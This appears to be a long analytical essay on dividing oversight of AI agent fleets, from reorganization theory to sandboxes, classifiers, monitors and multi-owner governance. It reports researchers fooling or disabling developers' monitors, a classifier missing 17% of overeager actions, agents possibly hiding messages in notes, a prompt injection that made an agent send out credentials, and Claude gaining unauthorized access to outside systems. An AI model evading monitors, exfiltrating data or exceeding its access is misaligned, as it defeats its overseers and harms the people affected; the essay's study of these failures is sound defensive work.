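McKinsey's *Reorganizing to capture maximum value quickly* describes a similar reversal at ABB, which makes power and automation equipment. In 1990, its chief executive divided the company into 5,000 profit centers. Profits soared, and the Financial Times named ABB Europe's most respected company three years in a row. Then growth slowed and departments came into conflict. The company also had 576 software systems for planning its resources. In 2002, a new chief executive merged divisions and centralized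 responsibility for profits.

### Why switching could beat staying put

In *Being Efficiently Fickle*, Nickerson and Zenger (2002) argue that a firm can gain by switching between structures even when conditions are stable. They start from the idea that formal structures come in only a few distinct kinds. For example, either division heads or headquarters control division budgets, and much else, such as pay and reporting lines, tends to follow from that choice.

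The best amount of autonomy may lie between what a centralized structure allows and what a delegated one allows. If so, a firm that keeps either structure will eventually have too little autonomy or too much.

But people don't change how they work on the day of a reorganization. The network company Cisco grouped its staff by type of customer until August 2001, when it regrouped them around 11 areas of technology. According to Tuck School of Business' *Corporations Change, But Networks Say How Fast*, employees kept their old contacts and still worked together across the new boundaries when a customer needed it. For a while, Cisco had the savings of the new structure and the customer service of the old one. *Renewal Through Reorganization*, which studies the same case, argues that informal organization can produce valuable behavior that the formal structure doesn't encourage.

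After a switch, practice moves gradually from one extreme toward the other and passes through the best level on the way. A firm that switches back in time can stay fairly close to that level, even though no available structure would keep it there. This is possible because habits change slowly, which managers usually regard as an obstacle.

A simple model of these swings uses a scale from 0, where headquarters decides everything in practice, to 1, where the divisions do, and assumes that 0.5 is best. As habits change, practice moves toward 0 under a centralized structure and toward 1 under a decentralized one, covering 20% of the remaining distance each quarter. The loss in each quarter is the square of the distance from 0.5, and each reorganization adds a further loss of 0.1.

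A firm that never switches ends up with autonomy at 0 or 1 and loses 0.25 every quarter. A firm that switches once a year settles into a cycle. In the year after it decentralizes, autonomy rises from 0.29 to 0.43, 0.55, 0.64 and 0.71. The firm then centralizes, and autonomy falls to 0.57, 0.45, 0.36 and back to 0.29.

| How often the firm switches | Loss from wrong autonomy, per quarter | Cost of switching, per quarter | Total |
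|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Every four years | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.125 |
| Every two years | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.065 |
| Every year | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Every half-year | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Every quarter | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

Switching once a year is best here. If each switch cost 0.5, the best interval would be about seven quarters, and if it cost more than about 2.2, the firm should not switch at all. In surveys of real reorganizations that McKinsey cites, a typical one took ten months from plan to practice, so a firm that switched every year would spend most of its time reorganizing. More than half of the executives surveyed said productivity fell during the reorganization, and only 23% said it had met its goals and improved performance.

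The result also disappears if either of two assumptions fails. If a structure that led to 0.5 were available, the firm should choose it and never switch. And if habits changed overnight, autonomy would always be 0 or 1, so switching would add costs without reducing the loss.

### How far the evidence goes

A firm could instead try to pursue both aims at once. Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012), in *Sailing into the wind*, compare this approach with switching for firms that need both exploration, the search for new products and methods, and exploitation, the improvement of what they already have. They reexamine well-known cases from the research on each approach. The cases suggest that switching may give better long-run performance and that pursuing both aims at once adds a further gain within the long periods between switches, so they conclude that the approaches work best together.

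The cases make the theory plausible but can't establish it. Well-known cases tend to be well known because something striking happened, and two of the three researchers had themselves proposed the theory. The pattern the theory predicts also has another possible explanation. In the calculation above, when the firm switches once a year, its loss peaks at 0.044 just before each switch and falls below 0.005 in the quarter after. A history of this firm would show trouble, then a reorganization, then recovery. But a history would look much the same if managers simply reacted to bad results and conditions later improved on their own.

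Kang, Kang and Kim (2017), in *An empirical examination of vacillation theory*, point out that case studies are better at producing hypotheses than at testing them, and that nobody had tested this one on a large sample. They used patents to measure how firms shifted between exploration and exploitation. Firms did worse if they shifted too rarely or too often, or if the shifts were too small or too large. The table also has its best result in the middle. However, patents record what a firm works on, not who decides, so this evidence supports the theory only indirectly.

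*Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation* (Luger, Raisch and Schimmer, 2018) offers some evidence on the other side. It followed insurers around the world from 1999 to 2014. Those that kept a steady balance between exploration and exploitation did better in the calmer years after 2005 and worse in the earlier years, which included the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. So a steady balance is possible, at least for these aims, and it seems to help in the stable conditions where Nickerson and Zenger's argument is most distinctive. The study didn't compare balanced firms with firms that switched on purpose, so switching might have worked even better.

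The closest test of this pattern is *Seeds of change* (Raveendran, 2020), which collected 102 reorganizations at 34 mobile phone makers between 1983 and 2008. Firms organized mostly by function, such as research or sales, tended to move next toward units built around products or markets, and vice versa. This might only be regression to the mean. If a firm picked each new structure at random, an extreme one would usually be followed by a less extreme one, and Raveendran had too few reorganizations per firm to rule this out.

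But chance wouldn't explain why firms with more functional units reorganized again sooner. Raveendran's explanation is that people with similar training learn to work together faster, so the structure's benefits and weaknesses both appear earlier. That fits the idea that habits determine the timing. The study is not direct evidence about centralization, though, because it measured how firms grouped their employees, and a firm can group people by product and still make every important decision at headquarters.

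### Less flattering explanations

Firms may swing for reasons that have little to do with efficiency, such as management fashion. When academics and journalists praised ABB's 5,000 profit centers, they gave other firms a reason to copy the structure whether or not it suited them. If the fashion changes, the same firms may all switch back.

New leaders may also reorganize to make their mark. Platt's decentralization, the later recentralization at Hewlett-Packard and ABB's reversal in 2002 all came with a new chief executive. But the new leader may not be the cause, since boards often replace a chief executive because they are already unhappy with how the company works. Raveendran still found the pattern after accounting for new chief executives, reorganizations elsewhere in the industry and financial performance, so neither fashion nor new leaders seem to fully explain it.

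Managers may also be reacting to whatever went wrong last. In *The Pendulum Stops Here*, an essay for managers, Krings-Klebe and Schreiner describe large organizations that pull control back to the center when performance falters and restore autonomy when growth returns. This explanation is partly compatible with Nickerson and Zenger's theory, because a manager who has never heard of it, but who switches whenever the current structure's problems become painful, could still switch at roughly the right times.

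The simplest explanation is that organizations switch because their environment changes. Hewlett-Packard's central computer project came when the industry was moving to a new generation of processors, and many of the phone makers' reorganizations coincided with the crash of 2001 or with the arrival of the iPhone and the mortgage crisis in 2007. *Why are we always restructuring the workplace?*, a blog post about Nickerson and Zenger's paper, counts five shifts at Hewlett-Packard in 16 years and attributes them to changing markets. That is a reasonable reading of the company's history, but Nickerson and Zenger argue instead that switching can be worthwhile even when conditions stay the same.

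Several of these causes probably affected both companies. Distinguishing between them matters for AI fleets because some carry over more than others.

### A fleet doesn't need an all-or-nothing structure

The idea that structures come in a few kinds is much less convincing for a fleet, because a company can set agents' permissions one at a time. The invented company could let teams rule on deleted tests, keep decisions about the login library at headquarters, and require approval for payments above $500. If it has only ten kinds of decision to assign, all equally important, it can always get within 0.05 of the best level of autonomy by delegating the right number. Its loss is then at most 0.0025 per quarter, compared with 0.042 for the best schedule of switching.

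Even firms aren't as limited as the theory assumes. Raveendran notes that many use hybrid structures that are hard to classify as centralized or decentralized, although the more complex hybrids are difficult to run, partly because employees work better with one or two supervisors than with several. An agent can follow one set of rules from headquarters and another from its team without this difficulty, as long as the rules don't conflict.

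Partial delegation is harder with the people who work with the agents than with the agents themselves. If headquarters overrules engineers so often that they stop reading the logs, authority that was half delegated on paper becomes centralized in practice. So there may still be only a few arrangements that work, with unworkable ones in between, but this limit comes from the engineers and applies only to decisions they make.

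### Do agents have habits?

A company can restart an agent with new instructions, and the agent won't remember how it worked yesterday. If nothing else preserved old habits, fleets would have no lag to exploit. In the calculation above, if habits closed 90% of the gap each quarter instead of 20%, a switch would save at most about 0.1 in total, which only matches the cost of switching. Updating permissions costs much less than reorganizing a firm, but a company that can update them that easily can also set them at the right level and leave them there.

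Fleets do have something like habits. Agents may keep notes between sessions, and they read shared documents that earlier agents wrote. Suppose headquarters gives teams control over some shared code, but a guide in the repository still tells agents to ask headquarters first. Agents will keep asking until someone edits the guide. The old contacts of Cisco's engineers presumably faded over time, but an old instruction has its full effect until it is removed, so it doesn't make the fleet's shift between centralization and delegation gradual.

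Training leaves tendencies that a restart can't remove. OpenAI's agents, for example, soon rebuilt the message board after repairs erased it. Such a tendency is closer to a fixed bias. It doesn't adapt to a new structure, even slowly, so switching between centralization and delegation doesn't correct it.

For some parts of oversight, a lag would be harmful anyway. In the theory, a lag helps because half-changed habits amount to a moderate level of autonomy. A moderate level makes sense for initiative, but not for a prohibition. If headquarters bans agents from opening customer records and agents on 40 of the 200 teams still follow an old document that allows it, 2,000 agents may break the rule.

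The people who run a fleet probably have its strongest habits. Engineers who have spent a year sending doubtful cases to headquarters will keep calling the same colleagues for advice after they gain the right to decide, much as Cisco's employees did. They may also be out of practice at judging the cases themselves, and regaining that skill may take months even though headquarters can transfer the decision right in a minute.

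A company can partly control how fast people adjust. When USA Today wanted its online business to develop separately from the print newsroom, it put the online staff on a different floor, and their old working relationships faded quickly, according to the Tuck School of Business. Vermeulen, Puranam and Gulati (2010), in *Change for Change's Sake*, see such disruption as useful because it breaks up isolated groups and stale routines. This is another reason to rotate overseers, which also makes collusion harder.

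### Incidents and delays

Fleets may still swing between centralization and delegation, but probably not for Nickerson and Zenger's reason. Headquarters has a strong argument for taking control after an incident, and the teams have a strong one for getting it back once central control causes delays.

Agent deployments already face pressure both to centralize and to delegate, but few reversals have been documented. The clearest case so far includes only a move toward centralization. OpenAI's on-call staff had let the tests continue, and after the break-in at Hugging Face the company began to centralize its incident response. If its new rule of pausing first after severe alerts stops a lot of harmless work, researchers will have good reason to ask for exceptions, but nobody has reported that yet. Anthropic faces pressure to delegate, since most delays in its agent sessions come from agents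 waiting for people. Employees there responded with better monitoring tools, which don't transfer any decision rights.

Large fleets are also too new to have much history. ABB took 12 years to reverse itself, but a fleet could do so in an afternoon, which makes it easier both to correct a mistake and to overreact.

Suppose the invented company has a 50% chance of a serious incident each year, regardless of who holds the decision rights. If it centralizes after every year with an incident and delegates after every year without one, it will change its structure in half of all years and gain nothing. It may think the changes are working, because a quiet year will follow half of its moves to the center.

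Some swings would be justified. Models improve quickly, so a decision that was too risky to delegate in spring may be safe to delegate by autumn, while a new kind of attack may require centralizing decisions that had been delegated. The insurers' experience suggests that a fixed balance is a poor choice when conditions are changing like this. But it is hard to tell a real change in conditions from a run of bad luck.

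With a fleet, headquarters could do this in a way Hewlett-Packard couldn't, by picking 100 of the 200 teams at random, delegating a decision to them, and keeping it central for the other 100. It could then compare the two groups' delays and the share of planted violations each caught, without waiting for a serious incident. This wouldn't work for the login library, because one team's bad change would affect teams in both groups.

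## How is oversight divided in fleets that run today?

One of the clearest accounts of how a large fleet divides its oversight comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, while a researcher directed them and a platform tracked what they still had to prove. In November, Martin described a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the researcher or the platform.

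### A lead, 999 helpers and several checks

The agents wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic asked them to prove the theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. It also gave them the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first proof. One agent, the lead, had instructions to split up the work and assign it. The other 999 had instructions to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks.

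Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, checked every command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Dividing and assigning the work | The lead agent |
| Limiting what an agent could reach | A separate sandbox for each agent |
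| Blocking single actions | The classifier, before each command or edit |
| Reviewing the team's actions | The offline monitor |
| Judging the proofs | Lean and an automatic grader |

Only the first row belongs to the lead. It worked in the same kind of sandbox as its helpers, and the classifier checked its commands too. The lead could reassign work when time was running out, but it had no role in deciding which commands were safe. That matters because the lead was under some pressure to finish, with 19 automatic reminders during the run of how much time was left.

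By the definitions used for the invented company, oversight of this fleet was centralized, because Anthropic set the same limits for every agent and no helper or lead could change them. Direction was also centralized, but it came from the lead. The helpers still had a good deal of freedom in how they proved their statements, and they coordinated through a shared database without asking the lead about everything.

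The sandboxes also limited how agents could communicate. Everything that left a sandbox went through one gateway, which passed requests to the model, the database and the code repository. An overseer therefore knew where to look for messages between agents, unlike an overseer of the OpenAI agents that used a software store to leave each other messages. Agents could still have hidden a message in an innocent-looking note, so a person or an automated system had to read the notes.

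No person could have read everything the team produced. Its output came to about 2 billion tokens, which would take roughly 100,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

### Why the results were easy to judge

An agent can't get a bad proof past Lean's checker by arguing for it. Headquarters in the invented company has no such check for a deleted test file or a redesigned database. Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what people think it means, but Anthropic supplied the 60 statements and their definitions, so the agents couldn't succeed by proving something easier.

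Lean also can't check how an agent behaved. An agent that broke into another machine to get more computing power could still have submitted a valid proof, so the run needed the classifier and the monitor even though its results were easy to check.

The agents also had no customers to email or payments to make, so most mistakes would only have wasted time. The second run used a third as many tokens as the first and produced a proof one-seventh as long, but these gains are hard to interpret because it also had a newer model and started with 47 existing results.

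Martin calls the run a toy experiment and concludes that such teams can reach ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries. That is reasonable for this kind of work, but the run provides little evidence about fleets whose output takes judgment to evaluate.

### Limiting damage when a check fails

Anthropic used several layers because it considers no single one sufficient. For example, one mode of Claude Code uses a similar classifier to decide whether a command may run, so that users don't have to approve each one. The news site Forkast reports that this classifier lets through about 17% of overeager actions, in which an agent does more than it should, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The proof run may have used a different classifier.

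If each of the 1,000 agents took one action a minute, the classifier would have blocked about 6,900 harmless actions at those rates, or about seven per agent, which is a minor nuisance. Its 17% miss rate for overeager actions is more worrying. If the offline monitor also missed 17% of them and its errors were independent of the classifier's, about 3% would get past both. That share would be higher if both tended to miss the same actions. The offline monitor also can't prevent the actions it catches, because it reviews them after they happen.

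A sandbox helps with both problems because it works whether or not anybody recognizes the action as harmful. Forkast describes a test in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious instruction. In 24 of 25 attempts, the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. A model checking for disobedience would have found none, since the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked internet access would have stopped the agent from sending the credentials.

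Microsoft took a similar approach with an agent that helps run cloud services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that human review made the agent safer but limited what it could do alone, while permanent credentials let it act more freely but increased the risk. As a compromise, Microsoft put the controls in the software around the model instead of relying on the model itself.

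Limits matter more as agents get more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. If training cut the chance of a failure to a quarter while wider access made each failure ten times as damaging, the expected damage would be two and a half times as high.

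In some fleets, the same agents direct the work and oversee it. Yegge (2026), in *Fences, not Sandboxes*, describes building a video game with 50 to 60 agents. Eighteen long-lived "officer" agents each head an area and run cheaper agents that do the implementation, reviews and monitoring. Yegge expects AI to be governed by laws more than by containment, and thinks today's emphasis on control makes sense mainly for weaker models. He is happy with the results, but an officer responsible for finishing a feature also runs the agents that review it. All 18 officers also use the same model, so a second officer's opinion may add little. These concerns matter less for one person's game than they would for a bank.

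### Agents that watch one component

Anthropic's engineers assign an agent, which they call a "superfan", to each component of the software that stores and merges their code, such as the cache or the queue where changes wait to be merged. They tell each superfan to be obsessed with its component's health. The engineers say the superfans detect subtle and novel problems that ordinary alerts miss (quoted in Congdon, 2026, *Agentic Monitoring*). They do not report how many problems the superfans caught or how often the superfans were wrong, and they have kept the ordinary alerts.

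A superfan oversees a component instead of an agent. In the invented company, a superfan for the login library would see the effects of every team's changes to it. It would have a good chance of noticing that two changes from the same afternoon had together locked customers out, which neither team's engineer could see from their own logs. But it could easily miss an agent that copied customer records to the wrong place, because the login library would keep working normally. A company therefore can't replace monitors of agents with monitors of components.

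Congdon, a software engineer, has worked since 2023 on detecting faults just after somebody changes a live system. In his experience, a central team could apply the same general health measures to every service, but those produced too many false alarms. It could instead have each team define its own measures, but the teams willing to do this carefully were mostly the ones whose changes were already safe.

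Agents may be able to get around this, because they can read a service's code and write a monitoring plan for it. Congdon built a prototype in which an agent writes the plan, ordinary software carries it out, and another agent investigates any alarm and passes serious ones to people. He reports that it found faults in systems he knew nothing about. Running the plan in ordinary software gave clearer signals and used far fewer tokens than having an agent watch continuously.

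The prototype supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI can bring local knowledge to the center, at least when that knowledge is in the code. It would not have had information from a customer's phone call, for example. Congdon also acknowledges that a person who knows a system deeply may still find a problem faster.

### Public agencies

Government agencies usually can't rearrange their oversight as quickly as software companies can. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. At these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity did most of the oversight of digital projects and could veto them. Staff consulted these units at specific points, such as when a project started or used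 a new kind of data, and oversight largely stopped after approval.

Several officials described the relationship as adversarial, and some cut back their projects before showing them to the units, much as Dessein's model of vetoes predicts. Projects went better when the units' experts joined the project team.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents would make this system unworkable. An agent produces too many events for a department to consult a separate unit about each one, so the departments that use agents have to oversee them day to day. But department staff may come to rely too much on the agents' judgment, and many already have heavy workloads. Schmitz and colleagues therefore conclude that some central oversight must remain, and that a central office should coordinate the departments' work. They think separate units could still handle testing before deployment and occasional audits.

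The study is more a forecast than a description of agents in use. Only one of the six officials knew of a body in their organization with formal authority over AI specifically. All six had taken a course on AI that the lead researcher coordinated, so they probably knew more about the subject than most officials. Still, the forecast fits the economics well, because departments have the local knowledge and the center is less exposed to their biases.

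### Matching oversight to the task

If no single arrangement suits every fleet, a company needs a way to choose one. Tomašev and colleagues propose deciding task by task, based on research about human organizations.

How much oversight a task needs depends partly on how easily somebody can verify the result. A formal proof can come from an untrusted agent, because a proof checker can verify it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive human review. Oversight also depends on whether an action can be undone, so drafting an email needs less supervision than sending it. Tasks that require a lot of background information raise a privacy problem, because every agent that gets the information could leak it.

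By these criteria, the proof run could proceed with little human oversight. A redesign of the login library scores worse on all of them because its quality is hard to verify, other teams soon build on it, and it involves customers' data.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn about long chains of delegation. People who accept somebody's authority tend to carry out a range of instructions without thinking about them. Researchers call this range the zone of indifference. For an AI agent, it includes nearly any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Suppose headquarters asks a lead to speed up testing, the lead tells a helper to deal with the slow tests, and the helper tells another agent to remove them. Each request looks harmless, but together they lead to the removal of tests that nobody at headquarters wanted to lose.

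One recommendation is to build agents that stop and question an ambiguous request even when it breaks no rule. Anthropic uses a simple version of this by instructing helpers to check unclear tasks with the lead. That instruction may not be enough, because agents tend to go along with whoever instructs them. Aviation researchers found a similar problem in cockpits, where a large gap in rank can keep junior crew from voicing concerns.

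Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that careful monitoring of critical tasks can be so expensive that it would be cheaper to give the work to a person. The proposal also requires somebody to classify the tasks. An agent that classifies its own work could avoid scrutiny by misclassifying it, so the company would probably want headquarters to write the criteria and have software apply them where possible.

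### A small test of where checks belong

In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Banerjee compared centralized, distributed and hybrid oversight of a three-agent team they built to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. One agent classified the question, another looked up information and drafted an answer, and the third shortened it. In the centralized version, a single check covered the finished answer. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own output and tried again if the output failed. The hybrid version ran extra checks only when the system had little confidence in the information it had found.

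Each version answered the same 50 questions, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Centralized | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |

The quality scores are too close to tell the three versions apart, because differences of 0.01 to 0.05 on 50 questions could easily be chance. The versions differed clearly in time, with distributed checks making the system almost five times slower, while the hybrid saved about a second compared with the single final check.

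The distributed version also scored higher on transparency, which measured how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools. This is unsurprising, since agents that check every step produce more explanation, and the higher score doesn't show that the explanations were accurate.

Caldeira and Banerjee suggest centralized checks for urgent work and distributed ones for high-risk or large-scale work, such as medical diagnosis. Their results support the advice about urgent work better than the rest, because none of the agents had a reason to misbehave and the experiment didn't measure how much harm each arrangement prevented. They recommend adversarial tests next. The agents in the distributed version also judged their own work, which Khullar and colleagues found makes a model more lenient. An engineer or a separate monitor close to the team might do better, but the experiment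 included neither.

### Outside tests of developers' monitoring

Outsiders have begun to examine how well monitoring works inside AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors this way, presumably because they do much of their planning in text that a monitor can read.

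OpenAI allowed a similar exercise, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Rein and Kaufman worked for three weeks with access to the company's code and the monitors' instructions. They focused on estimating what share of agents' activity the monitors covered and on whether agents could disable the monitors, and found several new vulnerabilities. They tested the system as it stood on July 21, so the findings don't cover the changes OpenAI was already making.

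Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes measures much like those in the proof run: sandboxes and classifiers that block actions, and monitors that review actions later. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, whose aims differ from what their developers want, was low. In METR's October review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

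Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Much of the safety may have come from limits on what the models could do, which won't last, so a company that copies Anthropic's arrangement because nothing terrible has happened there would be drawing the wrong lesson.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. That review was about AI that speeds up AI research, so it isn't a second test of the monitoring.

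### Agents that nobody was watching

Several known failures happened because the agents weren't monitored. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's own Risk Report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The attack on Hugging Face is another example, since OpenAI hadn't run its monitors on the tests involved.

A search for past incidents can have the same gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A search of about 141,000 records found three of the cases by the end of July. The fourth had happened in January, but Anthropic found it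 only in August because the first search had left out the records that contained it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A central office with complete records could rule out other cases across the company, which no local overseer could have done. But the search took place months after the first incident and could find only the kind of failure that Anthropic already knew to look for.

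### What fleets have not yet measured

Most evidence about working fleets comes from the people who run them. Anthropic describes its own proof run and superfans, and Yegge and Congdon assess systems they built. These accounts may all be accurate, but people are more likely to write about arrangements that worked. The outside reviews are more independent, though they depend on the companies for access.

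No published account seems to give the share of misbehavior that human and software overseers together catch in a working fleet. None seems to compare central and delegated oversight within the same fleet, either. The number of alarms isn't enough to measure the share caught or to compare the two arrangements, because a month with few alarms could mean that the agents behaved well or that the overseers missed their misbehavior.

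The invented company's comparison between 100 delegated teams and 100 centralized ones could help fill this gap, and it wouldn't have to be very large. The company would need to plant about 700 violations in each group, or seven per team, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 90% and 85%. It would need more if the violations were too similar, since one blind spot could then determine the result for a whole group.

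## Who oversees agents that belong to different owners?

The invented company could run that comparison because it owns all 10,000 agents. Headquarters can read their logs, change their permissions and order any of them to stop. When agents from several companies meet on a shared website or market, nobody has all of those powers over every agent. Each owner can see and stop only its own. An owner may also have little reason to look for harm from these interactions, because it often falls on others, such as customers when sellers' agents match prices.

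Mistakes also become harder to undo. Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government gives the example of an agent with permission to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, its owner realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its permission only at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. The owner then has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, whereas headquarters could cancel a deal between two of its own agents.

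### Three tiers and four practices

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations accept common rules, which they may have written together or taken from a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and it is safest to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile.

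An organization can change tiers without noticing. For example, a company that builds a customer service agent to talk to people loses full control of the system once a customer sends an agent instead. The tiers can also apply inside a firm, because a team with its own authority and interests can count as an organization. Some of the invented company's 200 teams may therefore act like separate owners, although headquarters can still overrule them.

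Reid and colleagues examine four practices at each tier. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and owners that caused it. Authorization means ensuring that each agent acts with somebody's permission. Oversight, in their narrower sense, means keeping agents' activity visible so that people can understand it and intervene. Evaluation means testing whether the agents and the whole system are fit for their purpose. Each tier has the difficulties of the previous tier and adds a new one.

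| Practice | One owner | Several owners, common rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The story is scattered over many agents' logs | Each firm's logs stop at its own boundary | Many agents have no identity that others can check |
| Authorization | An agent may act on a request that nobody approved | An owner can't reverse a deal alone | An agent that copies itself could outlive its owner's permission |
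| Oversight | Agents act faster than people can review | No firm sees the overall pattern | Agents' messages may become unreadable to people |
| Evaluation | Agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together | No firm can test the other firms' agents | Other agents may hide what they can do, and tests go out of date |

Some problems remain unsolved even with one owner. Fleet owners lack good standard methods for testing a whole fleet, and risk assessors are reluctant to approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. Further training may make agents' reasoning unreadable, and companies rarely share data about failures. With several owners, vendors' incompatible standards hinder shared tools, and firms lack places to test their agents together over long periods.

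Open environments add five more problems. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, and reputation systems can't yet resist fake identities. Nobody can halt a failure that spreads across platforms, or reliably detect a few agents gaining a large share of the population's capabilities. And if agents build more of their own environment, people may no longer be able to read the messages agents send each other. No single company can solve these problems, because the solutions work only if many organizations adopt them.

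### An overloaded booking platform

Suppose five travel firms each run 2,000 agents that look for cheap seats on the same booking platform, which can handle 1,000 searches a second. When fares drop, every agent searches once every five seconds. That makes 400 searches a second from each firm and 2,000 in total. Each firm's overseers see their agents doing their jobs at a rate the platform could easily handle. After ten minutes the backlog is 600,000 searches, and a person looking for a seat waits ten minutes for an answer.

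One firm can't fix this by cutting its own searches. If it halved them, the platform would still receive 1,800 a second, and the firm's customers would lose seats to its rivals' customers. Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail for this reason and conclude that the common rules have to enforce limits.

The example is realistic. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* describes a man who wanted one airline ticket and used Claude Code to pull 881,076 fare options from the Etihad Airways website. Searches cost travel companies money, and an agent can keep searching long after a person would have stopped. Agent traffic is also growing quickly. *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026) reports an eightfold rise between August and October 2026, and *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) cites a 100-fold increase recorded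 by Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents. The two figures probably cover different periods and kinds of traffic.

Several parties could respond to the overload. The speeds below are rough guesses.

| Who | What they could notice | What they could do | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | The total load and the accounts behind it | Slow, charge or block accounts | Seconds |
| A firm's own overseers | Slow replies to their agents | Pause their agents | Minutes, once they know their agents are part of the cause |
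| A registry of agent identities | Complaints from platforms | Withdraw an identity | Hours |
| Regulator | Complaints and incident reports | Order changes or impose fines | Months |
| Court | A lawsuit | Award damages | Years |

### A central operator or regulator

The operator is in the best position to stop the overload. It could limit each of the five firms to 200 searches a second before anyone there had read an alert. Reid and colleagues suggest quotas, prices, and automatic circuit breakers that slow or pause activity when total use crosses a threshold. They would keep the threshold secret so that agents can't game it.

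But the operator has a financial interest in blocking agents. Tunguz reports that United Airlines and Amazon block shopping agents at checkout, and attributes this to the money they make from advertising and extras such as seat upgrades and trip insurance. These bring in 12% to 20% of revenue, which is at least as much as the companies' operating profit. An operator with that much at stake might block agents when its platform is nearly idle and call it protection against overload. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) relays a report by The Verge that more websites are blocking agents. Blocking can also make agents harder to oversee, because an owner can send an undeclared agent through the pages meant for people.

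The operator also controls only its own platform. If it blocks the five firms, their agents may send the same 2,000 searches a second to a competitor.

A regulator could cover every platform and check whether operators' limits are fair, but it would be far too slow to stop an overload in progress. It may also lack staff. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, only some of whom worked on regulation or safety. The paper suggests the office could start by pooling the information that companies already have to report, since no single company can see how agents interact across a market.

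### What the law requires so far

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, concern high-risk systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can monitor, override and stop it. The company that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend it if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Act doesn't clearly require the company using the system to carry out the oversight measures that the provider designed. Providers must also report a serious incident if they can establish that their system caused it.

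These duties don't apply yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Even then, an agent that only books travel would probably not count as high-risk, because the category mostly covers safety components and areas such as education and justice. A general-purpose agent might count unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses. The booking platform neither provides nor uses the agents that visit it, so these duties probably wouldn't bind its operator. Travelers who missed their seats couldn't sue under the Act, though other EU laws might help them.

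California and New York have passed laws that put duties on large AI developers. Those laws would do little about a small travel firm that runs another company's model.

### Identities, records and liability

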